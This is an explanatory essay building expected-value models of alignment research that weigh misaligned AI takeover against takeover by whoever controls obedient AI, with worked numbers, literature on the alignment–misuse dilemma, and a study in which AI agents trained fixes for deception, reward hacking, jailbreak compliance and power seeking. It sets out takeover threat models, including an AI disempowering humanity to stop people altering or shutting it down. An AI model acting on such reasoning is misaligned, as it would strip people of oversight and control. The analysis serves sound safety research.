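# Expected-value models of AI alignment that account for who controls advanced AI

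## The decision these models inform

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Leading AI companies and academic safety researchers treat it as a main route to safe AI, because a very capable system with its own goals might take power away from people. An expected-value model of alignment quantifies how much good this research does. The simplest version counts only how much the research reduces the chance that advanced AI escapes human control. A fuller version also accounts for who controls the AI if it does not escape, since research that makes a system obedient also makes it more useful to whoever controls it.

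A funder deciding whether to pay for alignment research, or a researcher deciding whether to do it, therefore needs to estimate how much success is worth if it gives somebody an obedient and very powerful system. The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that people who solve alignment will probably use the solution to build AI that follows human orders. A second post, *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, argues that any method that could reliably point an AI at universal flourishing could point it at anything else, so technical success leaves some person or group deciding what the future will be.

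Alignment research may not succeed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes alignment as unsolved and quotes an admission from the leadership of a frontier AI company that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear whether existing research directions will suffice as systems grow more capable. A grant therefore changes the probabilities of different outcomes, and expected value is the standard tool for valuing such a change.

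### Expected value in a two-outcome case

An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, advanced AI either escapes human direction, scored at 0, or stays under it, scored at 100. If the chance of escape is 20 per cent, the expected value is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80. A research programme that cuts the chance of escape to 15 per cent raises the expected value to 85, so the programme is worth 5 points.

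With the same probabilities, the programme's effect on expected value depends on who is in charge. If the AI would obey someone under whom the future scores only 40, the programme raises the expected value from 32 to 34, a gain of 2. If the future under that person scores −20, worse than one in which the AI had seized control for itself, the expected value drops from −16 to −17 and the programme does harm. The research is equally successful in every version, and only the score for human direction differs.

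### What the terms mean

"Alignment" has several meanings, and the choice among them affects the answer. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that researchers call alignment: reliably performing the tasks people set, avoiding harmful social trends, and avoiding a takeover by powerful systems. They argue that these can conflict. For instance, training a chatbot to hallucinate less may reduce misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object to the resulting gain in competence.

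The models need a narrow definition of alignment, on which an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) adopts the same definition. A system that helps a dictator stay in power can then be perfectly aligned, which sounds odd to anyone who uses the word as praise. But if "aligned" meant "good for everyone", successful alignment would be good by definition, and nobody would need to ask who controlled the system.

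Value alignment, by contrast, means that an AI system pursues good ends for their own sake, even when an operator orders otherwise. A value-aligned system would refuse the dictator, but somebody still has to choose its values. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that alignment methods serve any purpose equally well, and that whoever defines the "intentions and values" determines whether the system protects people or oppresses them. They report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline to answer, roughly half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The technique that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb also works for refusing these prompts. This is good evidence that states already use alignment methods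 for their own ends, but much weaker evidence about anyone seizing decisive power. Ball and Hackemann do not call for a halt to alignment research.

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems that no human group directs gain decisive power over the world. In a human takeover, one person or a small group gains that power by using AI that obeys them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counts both among the worst catastrophes it can imagine. Its constitution for Claude, quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), lists a global takeover by AIs with goals contrary to humanity's alongside an illegitimate seizure of power by a group of humans, possibly including Anthropic or its employees. The mechanisms differ, though they can coexist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that misuse can occur without any divergence between the system and its user, because the user supplies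 the harmful objective and the AI changes what that user can accomplish.

The controller is the person, company, state, coalition or wider public whose wishes advanced AI carries out if there is no misaligned takeover. Calling someone a controller does not imply wrongdoing. An elected government that uses AI within the law and a general who has used it to stage a coup are both controllers, but only the general has carried out a human takeover.

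### The AGI alignment dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give the fullest philosophical statement of the problem. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as hypothetical AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. They assume that such a system pursues goals and could dominate humanity if it tried.

Suppose first that the AGI is misaligned. The argument that this is dangerous rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring power and resources, help with a very wide range of final goals. A system with almost any unintended goal would therefore have a reason to acquire power and resources and to stop people from interfering, so it would disempower humanity if it could. People might lose control of their future or die out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this an AGI takeover catastrophe.

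If the AGI is instead aligned, it pursues what the relevant humans want, even when that is thoughtless or malicious. People with a monopoly on such a system could take control covertly or manipulate a population into accepting them as leaders. If many people have access, any one of them could try to subjugate the rest. This danger depends on alignment because nobody can carry out a long plan with a machine that does not reliably follow it. The argument therefore presents a dilemma, since the remedy for AI takeover also supplies something that large-scale misuse needs.

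The second danger, which they call an AGI misuse catastrophe, includes more than human takeover. They also discuss users who obtain biological weapons with an AGI's help. An attack with such weapons could kill enormous numbers of people without putting anyone in charge. A modeller who uses the dilemma has to either treat such attacks as a separate outcome or subtract the harm they do from the value of the futures in which they happen.

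### Objections to the takeover horn

Sharadin, in a 2024 paper that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss, denies that extreme power-seeking is useful enough to an AI system that we should expect it. He argues that whether an action promotes a goal depends on the alternatives, and that gathering extreme power does not generally promote a goal any further than gathering a moderate amount. Disempowering humanity also has drawbacks, and a capable system might find specialised means that serve its goal better than power does.

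Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently superior system would find disempowering humanity so easy that even a small reduction in the chance of people altering its goals or destroying it would make doing so worthwhile. They also expect developers to build systems with open-ended goals, such as "maximize pleasure", which has no limit in time or space, unlike "have fun tonight". Extreme resources plausibly help with such goals. They argue that having better means to its goals would not stop a system from also seeking power, just as people look after their health in other ways even though drinking water may matter most for staying alive.

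This reply depends largely on the assumption that AGI could overpower humanity without losing much. Sharadin's objection remains fairly strong for weaker systems or those with closed-ended goals, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that some misaligned systems may pose a comparatively low takeover risk.

Another objection is that AGI may not be a coherent maximiser. Training might produce competing habits that different situations activate, rather than a single goal that the system pursues without limit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that planning is too useful for an AGI to lack, and that a planner would notice the value of power. Habits could also lead to power-seeking, because training selects them for their usefulness. The two philosophers compare AGI to superintelligent extraterrestrials on their way to Earth, who would still be far too dangerous for comfort even if every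 theory about their motives had failed. The analogy is a fair argument for caution, but it doesn't help estimate the size of the risk. They claim only that the takeover argument is credible on current research, pending extensive empirical evidence.

### Objections to the misuse horn

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raise the most serious objection here themselves. Alignment always has a target, the group whose goals the system shares. If the target is a company's board, the system gives no weight to the interests of anyone outside the board, and the board can use it against them. But if the target includes every moral patient (every being whose interests count morally), there is nobody whose interests the system disregards. They concede that the definition of alignment alone therefore cannot prove that alignment raises the risk of misuse.

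They reply that, in practice, whatever target the developers choose at the start, other people can use the same techniques to point the system somewhere else. Designers can retrain it, a government can coerce the designers, and anyone who steals the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) is effectively in the designers' position. On present systems, a tiny amount of further training can overwrite safety behaviour. How much particular techniques add to the danger is a separate empirical question, which they examine method by method.

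Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that developers will reliably build an AGI that resists misuse on its own account, which would be a step towards value alignment, though they grant that a highly autonomous system with that goal would mostly succeed. One reason is that customers want an assistant that does what they ask. Some safety researchers also want corrigibility, meaning that people can correct a system from outside, but owners who can correct a system can also repurpose it. Training might also succeed only in part, and leave a system controllable enough to be useful for a catastrophe but with values too weak to make it refuse.

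### Why they call it a tradeoff

Even after answering the objections, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not conclude that every path fails. They describe a tradeoff that depends on context. Other things equal, more alignment lowers the risk of takeover and raises the risk of misuse, by amounts we can determine only from evidence.

Alignment comes in degrees. An intermediate amount might prevent a takeover without making catastrophic misuse likely, or it might barely reduce takeover risk and still enable a single disastrous act of misuse. Alignment also varies over time. A system is statically aligned with a group if its goals match the group's goals now, and dynamically aligned if it keeps matching them as they change. Dynamic alignment is more useful to a would-be dictator because the system will still support the plan after it is revised. Static alignment is less useful, and it can become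 misalignment when the group's goals change.

Social conditions also matter. Less intense competition between developers would plausibly lower the risks of misalignment and misuse, because racing encourages developers to be careless about both. Publishing a powerful model's weights is harder to judge. It gives more people the chance to misuse the model and makes safe deployment harder to ensure, but it also helps independent safety researchers and spreads power more widely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that even if alignment techniques inevitably raised misuse risk, using them might still be worthwhile, depending on how much each risk changed.

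### From the argument to a model

Checking that last condition requires a calculation, which the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini comes close to setting up in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*. The paper replies to Inchul Yum, who argued in 2024 that progress on alignment probably makes the world less safe because it helps malicious actors control AI. Yum listed good and bad results of aligned AI, among them better cancer detection and wider surveillance, and judged that the bad outweighed the good. Kirk-Giannini objects that most of these results would occur with or without alignment work. He argues that the work should be judged by the difference it makes compared with a baseline, such as AI research continuing at its normal rate with no alignment strategy. He also notes that Yum's list of dangers omits a misalignment catastrophe, which alignment research exists to prevent.

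His first approximation compares the probability of a safe outcome with and without the alignment strategy, which treats every unsafe outcome as equally bad. Later he refers to expected disutility, which allows a rogue AI that destroys humanity to count for more than a terrorist attack. Models that account for who controls advanced AI need this second form.

An explicit model shows which input the conclusion depends on. Yum suggests that misaligned systems often produce results that are "relatively harmless or benign", and gives the example of a virtual assistant that responds unhelpfully about where to find cheese. Kirk-Giannini accepts that if misalignment were sure to be benign, trading it for more misuse would be a mistake. So a large part of their disagreement is about how much harm to expect from misaligned AI, and a reader who expects advanced agents to fail more harmfully than a virtual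 assistant can change that number and see how the result changes. A model can also clarify wider disputes. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that maps opinions about AI risk, finds eight speakers who argue that civilisational danger comes from human misuse and not from autonomous AI, and seven who warn that concentrated AI power enables authoritarian control. Someone in the first group would enter a takeover probability near zero. The second group's warning affects different inputs, who the controllers are and what they would do, and a person can hold that view while also fearing a misaligned takeover.

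A model cannot supply evidence for its inputs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in terms of risks that are "plausible" or "substantial", and replacing those words with 20 per cent adds no knowledge about AI. It only makes the assumption visible. The arithmetic treats a careful estimate and a guess in the same way, which is why most of the labour in building a model goes into choosing the inputs and testing them:

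1. List the outcomes and write the equation that combines their probabilities and values.
2. Estimate how far the alignment work lowers the probability of a misaligned takeover, and whether the work itself changes who ends up in control.
3. Assign a probability to each possible controller, on the assumption that no misaligned takeover occurs.
4. Value the future under each of those controllers.
5. Value a misaligned takeover on the same scale, leaving open at the start whether it is worse than a human takeover.
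6. Vary the controller probabilities to find the point at which the work stops helping and starts to do harm.
7. Compare the result with published estimates, after checking that they cover the same outcomes, and keep only the conclusions that survive reasonable changes to the inputs.

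## Writing the model as an equation

A model of what alignment work is worth starts from a short list of ways the future could go. Either there is a misaligned takeover, or one of several possible controllers directs the AI. The expected value of the future is then:

EV = m·V_M + (1−m)·Σ q_i·V_i

Here m is the probability of a misaligned takeover, and V_M is the value of the future if one happens. With probability 1−m, some controller is in charge instead. The letter i numbers the possible controllers. For each controller, q_i is the probability that it is in charge, given no misaligned takeover, and V_i is the value of the future if it is. The expression Σ q_i·V_i means the sum of q_i·V_i over all controllers. Because the q_i sum to one, this is an average of the V_i, weighted by how likely each controller is to be in charge.

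The equation treats the future as a lottery, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines as an option that gives each of several prizes some chance. This lottery has two stages. The first determines whether misaligned AI takes over, and the second determines who controls advanced AI.

Each V is a value given that the outcome has happened, and this can differ a lot from a general opinion of the people or machines involved. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a post from the research organisation Forethought, argues that an AI or a person who has seized power probably has much worse values than we would expect of AI systems or people in general. The post adds that values may vary more widely among AI systems than among humans, so AI systems could have better values on average while those that take over have worse values than humans who do.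 A good opinion of today's chatbots therefore doesn't by itself justify a high V_M.

### The running example

All the numbers in the following table are invented to show how the equation works, and later calculations reuse them. On the scale used here, 0 is a future with nothing of value and 1 is the best future people could realistically achieve. A future worse than nothing would have a negative value.

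| Outcome | Probability given no misaligned takeover (q) | Overall probability | Conditional value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | – | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| Broadly shared control | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| One authoritarian state | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| One person or small group | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.1 |

The controller average is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.41. The expected value is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 0.348. The two probability columns differ because a controller can be in charge only if no misaligned takeover occurs. The small group has a 20 per cent chance of being in charge in futures without a misaligned takeover, and a 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent chance overall.

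### What a lower takeover probability is worth

Suppose alignment work lowers m by an amount d and changes nothing else. The new expected value is (m−d)·V_M + (1−m+d)·Σ q_i·V_i. If we subtract the old expected value, every term containing m cancels, which leaves

gain = d × (Σ q_i·V_i − V_M)

The expression in brackets is the value gap, the controller average minus the value of a misaligned takeover. (The derivative of EV with respect to m is V_M − Σ q_i·V_i, the negative of the value gap.) Because EV is linear in m, the formula is exact for reductions of any size if the other inputs don't change.

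In the running example the value gap is 0.41 − 0.1 = 0.31, so cutting takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.31 = 0.0031 to the expected value. If m were 80 per cent, the expected value would be much lower, at 0.162, but going from 80 to 79 per cent would still add 0.0031. Two people who disagree about how likely a misaligned takeover is can therefore agree on whether cutting the risk by one point is good, and on how good. Their disagreement does affect how much risk there is to cut. For someone who puts m at one in a thousand, alignment work that removed the risk completely would add only 0.00031.

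### Choosing the scale

The choice of 0 and 1 is a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that utilities of this kind are unique only up to a positive linear transformation, so we can multiply them all by the same positive number and add the same constant to each. If we multiply every value in the running example by 100 and subtract 10, the expected value changes from 0.348 to 24.8 and the gain from one percentage point changes from 0.0031 to 0.31. The gain stays positive, and the work keeps its rank among other projects valued on the same scale.

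The gain is about 0.9 per cent of the expected value on the first scale and 1.25 per cent on the second. Because the percentage depends on where the zero is, a claim that some programme "improves the future by 1 per cent" means nothing unless we know which zero it uses.

Many models set the value of catastrophe to zero. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of scientific progress against its dangers, assigns zero to all utility after a civilisation-ending event, and notes that the true figure need only be very small relative to the alternatives. With V_M at zero, the equation shortens to (1−m) times the controller average, which is the form of the published Surviving and Flourishing model. This is reasonable if nothing of value could follow the event, but a misaligned takeover might leave people alive, or leave AI systems whose own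 lives have value, so it is safer to keep V_M as a separate symbol. A modeller can still use misaligned takeover as the zero point, but must then measure the value of every controller from that point too. In the running example, the three controllers would then score 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the gap would still be 0.31. Changing V_M to zero without adjusting the other values raises the gap to 0.41, which makes alignment work look about a third more valuable only because the values are measured from different zero points.

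### The break-even probability

To see how bad the controllers would have to be before alignment work did harm, suppose there are only two of them, a good one with value V_G and a bad one with value V_B. Let p be the probability of the bad one. The controller average is (1−p)·V_G + p·V_B, and the work neither helps nor harms when this average equals V_M. Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

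p = (V_G − V_M) / (V_G − V_B)

Below this probability alignment work helps, and above it the work does harm.

With shared control as the good controller and the small group as the bad one, the break-even probability in the running example is (0.6 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1) = 1. Even if the small group were certain to end up in charge, alignment work would be worthless but not harmful, because the example gives that group the same value as misaligned AI. If the small group's value were −0.4, the break-even probability would be 0.5 / 1.0, or 50 per cent.

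In a model with more than two controllers, V_G is replaced with the average value across all controllers except the bad one, weighted by probability. For shared control and the authoritarian state, that average is (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.4875. With the small group still at −0.4, the break-even probability falls to about 44 per cent, because the alternative to the small group is now less attractive. This calculation keeps shared control and the authoritarian state in their original ratio of five to three. A different ratio would change the result, which is one reason to vary the inputs later.

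The formula gives a probability between 0 and 1 only if V_M lies between V_B and V_G. If misaligned takeover is worse than either controller, the result is above 1 and the work is never harmful, however likely each controller is. If misaligned takeover is better than both, the result is negative and the work is always harmful.

Decision theorists use the same calculation to measure preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, somebody likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To measure how much they like Bangkok, we find the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that they would find equally attractive. If that lottery gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three-quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff in their preferences. In our model, misaligned takeover corresponds to Bangkok, and the break-even probability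 corresponds to the chance of Amsterdam. A modeller who cannot think of a number for V_M can therefore ask what chance of the bad controller would make them indifferent between having some human controller and having misaligned AI in charge, then calculate V_M from the answer.

### When controller probabilities cannot change the sign

Suppose no controller is worse than misaligned takeover, so that every V_i is at least V_M. Since the q_i sum to one, V_M equals Σ q_i·V_M, and we can rewrite the value gap as

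Σ q_i·V_i − V_M = Σ q_i·(V_i − V_M)

The q_i are probabilities, so none of them is negative, and by assumption no bracket is negative. The sum therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive if at least one controller with some chance of being in charge is strictly better than misaligned takeover. So the controller probabilities affect the size of the gain from alignment work but cannot turn it into a loss.

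In the running example, the gap is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.31. Depending on the probabilities, it could be anywhere from 0, if the small group were certain to be in charge, to 0.5, if shared control were certain. If any controller is worse than misaligned takeover, a high enough probability of that controller makes the gap negative.

A modeller who is confident that any human controller would be at least as good as misaligned AI therefore doesn't need precise controller probabilities to know whether reducing m is good, only to compare alignment work with other uses of the money. A modeller who thinks a sadistic dictator would be worse than misaligned AI needs the probabilities for both questions.

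### Work that shifts control

The proof holds the controller probabilities fixed, and alignment work may not leave them fixed. A technique that makes AI systems follow orders more reliably might, for example, let a small group do without the soldiers and officials who could have refused to take part in a coup. Write Δq_i for the change in the probability of controller i. These changes sum to zero, because one controller's added probability has to come from the others. The total effect of the work is then approximately

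change in EV = d × (Σ q_i·V_i − V_M) + (1−m)·Σ Δq_i·V_i

The second term is the value of the shift in control. (An exact version multiplies it by 1−m+d, the chance of having a human controller after the work instead of before, but for small changes the difference is negligible.)

Suppose the work in the running example lowers m by one percentage point and also moves one percentage point of conditional probability from shared control to the small group. The first term is still 0.0031, and the second is 0.8 × 0.01 × (0.1 − 0.6) = −0.004. The work causes a net loss of about 0.0009, even though no controller in the example is worse than misaligned AI. A shift of about 0.78 percentage points would cancel the benefit.

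If m were 80 per cent, the same shift would reduce expected value by only 0.001, and the work would have a net benefit of about 0.0021. The loss would be smaller because the shift only affects futures with a human controller, and there would be fewer of those. Pessimists about misaligned takeover therefore have less reason to worry about shifts in control than optimists do, even if they agree on how good each controller would be.

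Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a "worst of both worlds", where partial alignment enables misuse but barely reduces takeover risk. In that case, d is close to zero, and the second term is negative if the misuse consists of seizing power. Their candidates for research that avoids the tradeoff include AI that follows learned habits and doesn't plan, and alignment with a very inclusive group. Inclusive alignment, if it worked, could make the shift in control positive by making shared control more likely. Estimating the size of the shift requires evidence about particular kinds of work.

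### A verbal model with interacting parts

People often reason about these quantities in words before writing an equation. A March 2024 draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, accompanying a back-of-the-envelope spreadsheet, starts from four questions: how morally aligned a superintelligent AI's goals will be, how morally aligned future human goals will be, how much such an AI will increase or decrease human agency, and how a given intervention would change the answers. The draft compares a world where superintelligence suddenly arises with one where AI safety research has boomed and one where AI governance has achieved one of its possible goals.

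The first question resembles asking for V_M, and the second resembles asking for the controller average. The third takes the place of 1−m, but it asks for a share of decisions rather than a probability. The author defines agency as the proportion of decisions made on the basis of someone's expressed preferences, so humans and AI can each determine part of the same future. A share can be used in the same arithmetic as a probability, but a future in which humans make 80 per cent of the decisions differs from an 80 per cent chance that humans make all of them. If AI systems made the few decisions that mattered most, treating the share as a probability could greatly overstate how good that future would be.

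Safety research affects more than one quantity in the equation. According to the draft, it increases human agency, makes any AI that people build more likely to have good goals, and may slightly improve human decisions, for example by preventing AI systems from manipulating people into extremism. The equation can include these effects if we let the values change as well. A small change in V_M changes the expected value by m times that amount. In the running example, raising V_M by 0.01 would add 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, nearly two-thirds of the gain from lowering takeover risk by one percentage point. So research that failed to prevent a takeover but made the resulting AI somewhat kinder could still be worth a good deal.

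The draft is less useful on who is in control, because it mostly treats human goals as a single quantity. A dictator's preferences are also "someone's", so a world where AI carried out all of one man's wishes could score very high on human agency. Splitting the human side by controller fixes this. The draft does say that more human agency doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but it still concludes that the future is much more likely to be good if people consciously steer AI's values.

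Some interactions are harder to include in the equation. A successful coup might end a race between AI developers and so make a later misaligned takeover less likely. But the plotters might also give their AI systems so much unsupervised power that a misaligned one could keep it. A measure that prevents coups may therefore raise or lower m as well as change the controller probabilities, so a modeller has to estimate both effects.

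### Assumptions behind the equation

The outcomes must be mutually exclusive, meaning that no future falls under two of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the underlying rule: the probability of "E or F" is the sum of their separate probabilities if E and F are mutually exclusive. Real cases can be hard to classify. For example, a general might take power with the help of AI systems that are only using him until they no longer need him. The modeller has to decide in advance whether to classify such a future by who seems to be in charge at first or by who ends up with lasting control, and then apply that choice to every input.

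The outcomes must also cover every possible future. For example, nuclear war might destroy civilisation before anyone builds advanced AI. Or AI systems with their own goals might earn money and trade alongside humans under a shared legal system, neither taking over nor simply carrying out anyone's wishes. A modeller can add such outcomes as further terms, or state that the model applies only to futures without them. A modeller who does neither assigns their probability to the other outcomes by mistake.

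A more doubtful assumption is that control is settled permanently at one decisive moment. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, criticises this way of thinking about alignment. He cites a call from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction, to stop AI development until "the alignment problem has been solved", as though it could be solved once and development could then safely resume. Großmann argues that safety needs continual work because AI systems, people and institutions keep changing one another. Systems that are each aligned can be harmful together, and using them can change the values people wanted them to follow.

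His position paper estimates none of the quantities in the equation, but it does affect how we should interpret them. We have to read m as the chance of misaligned takeover over the whole period in question. A risk of about 1.1 per cent a year, for instance, accumulates to 20 per cent over twenty years. Each V_i also has to include whatever goes wrong after controller i is in charge. If every controller in the running example later had a 10 per cent chance of losing control to misaligned AI, each V_i would become 0.9·V_i + 0.1·V_M, and the value gap would shrink by a tenth, from 0.31 to 0.279, without changing sign. If the later risk differed between controllers, their ranking could change, and a modeller who expected this would do better to represent the future as a series of stages.

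The last assumption is that we can add the values together. This requires more than ranking the controllers from best to worst, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Two gambles each have two equally likely outcomes, with values of 2 and 4 in the first and 0 and 5 in the second, so their averages are 3 and 2.5. If the numbers only express a ranking, we can replace the 5 with a 10, since it is still the highest, but then the second gamble has the better average. The values in the model must therefore express how much better one future is than another. People may be unable to make such comparisons between very different futures. According to the encyclopedia, it isn't clear that someone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and comparing a permanent dictatorship with rule by an unknown AI is surely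 harder.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rational choice covers alternatives to expected utility. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, for example, would not use the plain weighted sum, and might reject a programme with a positive value gap because it left a small chance of an appalling dictator.

### Structural mistakes

The easiest mistake is to count human takeover twice. Suppose a modeller adds a separate outcome, "human takeover, 16 per cent, value 0.1", to the running example but forgets to remove the small group from the list of controllers. The error is hard to see because the three main probabilities still sum to 100 per cent, with 20 per cent for misaligned takeover, 16 for human takeover and 64 for everything else. But the small group still has a fifth of the 64 per cent, so its total chance rises from 16 to almost 29 per cent, and the expected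 value falls from 0.348 to about 0.298. To fix this, the modeller has to remove the group from the list and rescale the other two controllers to 62.5 and 37.5 per cent, which returns the expected value to 0.348. A modeller makes the same error by lowering the value of an authoritarian state because a clique might capture it, while also listing that clique as a controller.

Another mistake is to treat "aligned" as "good". Giving every future without a misaligned takeover a value of 1 assumes that every possible controller, including the small group, would produce the best achievable future. In the running example, this raises the value gap from 0.31 to 0.9 and makes alignment work look almost three times as valuable as it is.

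The word "misaligned" can cause the opposite confusion when people apply it to anything that turns out badly. Großmann imagines an AI system in the year 2000 that invents the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The system might reasonably count as aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later severely harmed society, someone judging only by results would have to call the system misaligned. He argues that we should judge alignment against a target fixed beforehand. A modeller who counted small-group control as misalignment because the outcome was bad would raise m in the running example from 20 to 36 per cent, and would credit alignment research with reducing a danger that it might be making worse.

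## Estimating what alignment work changes

Alignment work lowers m, the probability of a misaligned takeover, by some amount d, and may change the controller probabilities q. Nobody can observe either change directly. Estimates of d draw on models of research effort and experiments with current systems, while estimates of the change in q rest almost entirely on arguments about how particular techniques work and who could use them.

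### What would have happened anyway

The amount d is takeover risk without the work minus takeover risk with it. Suppose a team is developing a technique that would lower the risk by 2 percentage points if it were ready before anyone built AGI, and another team has a 75 per cent chance of finding the same technique in time. Funding the first team lowers the risk by only 0.5 points, which is worth 0.00155 in the running example instead of 0.0062.

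The other team often works for an AI developer, which has a commercial incentive to make AI follow instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that this incentive can lead a company to align its systems with users even when this weakens safeguards against misuse or misalignment. Philanthropic or government funding therefore probably makes more difference when it pays for safety work that doesn't also improve the product.

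### A career model from 2022

A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum was an early attempt to estimate the value of one person's career in AI safety, using a table and a spreadsheet. The author put the chance of AGI within twenty years at only about 20 per cent, and deliberately concentrated on scenarios in which AI develops slowly to see how far opinions would have to change before the career stopped looking worthwhile.

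In the scenarios where safety work plausibly mattered, the first version assumed that the research community had a 10 per cent chance of averting disaster if AI would be misaligned by default. It divided that chance by the expected number of researchers, so with 1,000 researchers, each would be credited with a hundredth of a percentage point.

A commenter objected that this gives the average contribution, when someone choosing a career needs the marginal one. A field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000, because the first researchers take the most promising problems. In response, the author added a correction in which the value of an additional researcher falls exponentially as the field grows. Users set the rate by answering a question about what would happen if the field were half its size.

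The answer to that question makes a large difference. If the contribution of the nth researcher is proportional to e^(−kn), then in a field of N people

marginal contribution ÷ average contribution = kN·e^(−kN) / (1 − e^(−kN))

If half the field would achieve 70 per cent of what the whole field achieves, one more researcher adds about 38 per cent of the average researcher's contribution, but this falls to about 5 per cent if half the field would achieve 90 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether 70 or 90 per cent better describes alignment research, and the choice changes d by a factor of seven.

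The commenter preferred a different production function (the relation between effort and results), in which each doubling of the field's cumulative effort, adjusted for quality, removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk. He thought that a fraction of 5 to 10 per cent would give results similar to or a bit smaller than the original ones. In the running example, a doubling that removes 5 per cent of the risk lowers m from 20 to 19 per cent. Lowering m by that one percentage point therefore takes as much effort as the field has made in its whole history, and the next doubling lowers it by slightly less. If the field had so far put in 1,000 researcher-years, one more would lower m by about 0.0015 percentage points. If it had put in only 100, one more would lower m by about ten times as much.

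Both functions assume smoothly diminishing returns, and another commenter doubted that anyone could know the shape so precisely. Research may have increasing returns over some range, for example if an organisation can finish a project that its members could not finish separately. A few exceptional researchers may also account for most of the progress. The author replied to the last point that someone who knows nothing about their own ability should expect to contribute the average, even if the typical researcher contributes less. People who have evidence about their ability, such as a record of published research, should use it.

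The author concluded that AI safety work looks extremely valuable unless someone holds "a pretty specific combination of confident beliefs". As a commenter pointed out, much of that value comes from the enormous number of people who might live in the future. The conclusion is therefore of little use for comparing alignment with other work that protects the same future.

The model has no term for who controls AI. If researchers avert the disaster, the model counts the whole future population as a benefit, whoever is in charge. The author considered readers who think humanity's future would be bad overall, and replied that a world run by a paperclip-maximizing AI would surely be worse. In the terms used here, the model assumes a large positive value gap and no shift in control. Commenters raised other ways safety research might backfire. It might give decision-makers a false sense of security,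 draw talented people into building more capable AI, or patch small failures that would otherwise have frightened society into adopting better safeguards. Each would reduce d and could make it negative.

### What automated researchers achieved

Experiments can measure something more concrete, namely how far research reduces particular kinds of bad behaviour in today's systems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do this research themselves. They chose ten failures:

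- sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief)
- compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards)
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is measured)
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents used one another's results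 to plan their next attempts. They could not train on the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For instance, a method that raised a model from 40 to 85 out of 100 closed 75 per cent of the gap. They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark it did not improve. They also excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

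According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods chosen for further testing reduced almost all the failures under Petri, a tool that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Agents that optimised for only one benchmark did not find methods that generalised.

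Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap across several runs, while six human researchers closed an average of 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents because the humans had one attempt each and could not revise their ideas, whereas the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest.

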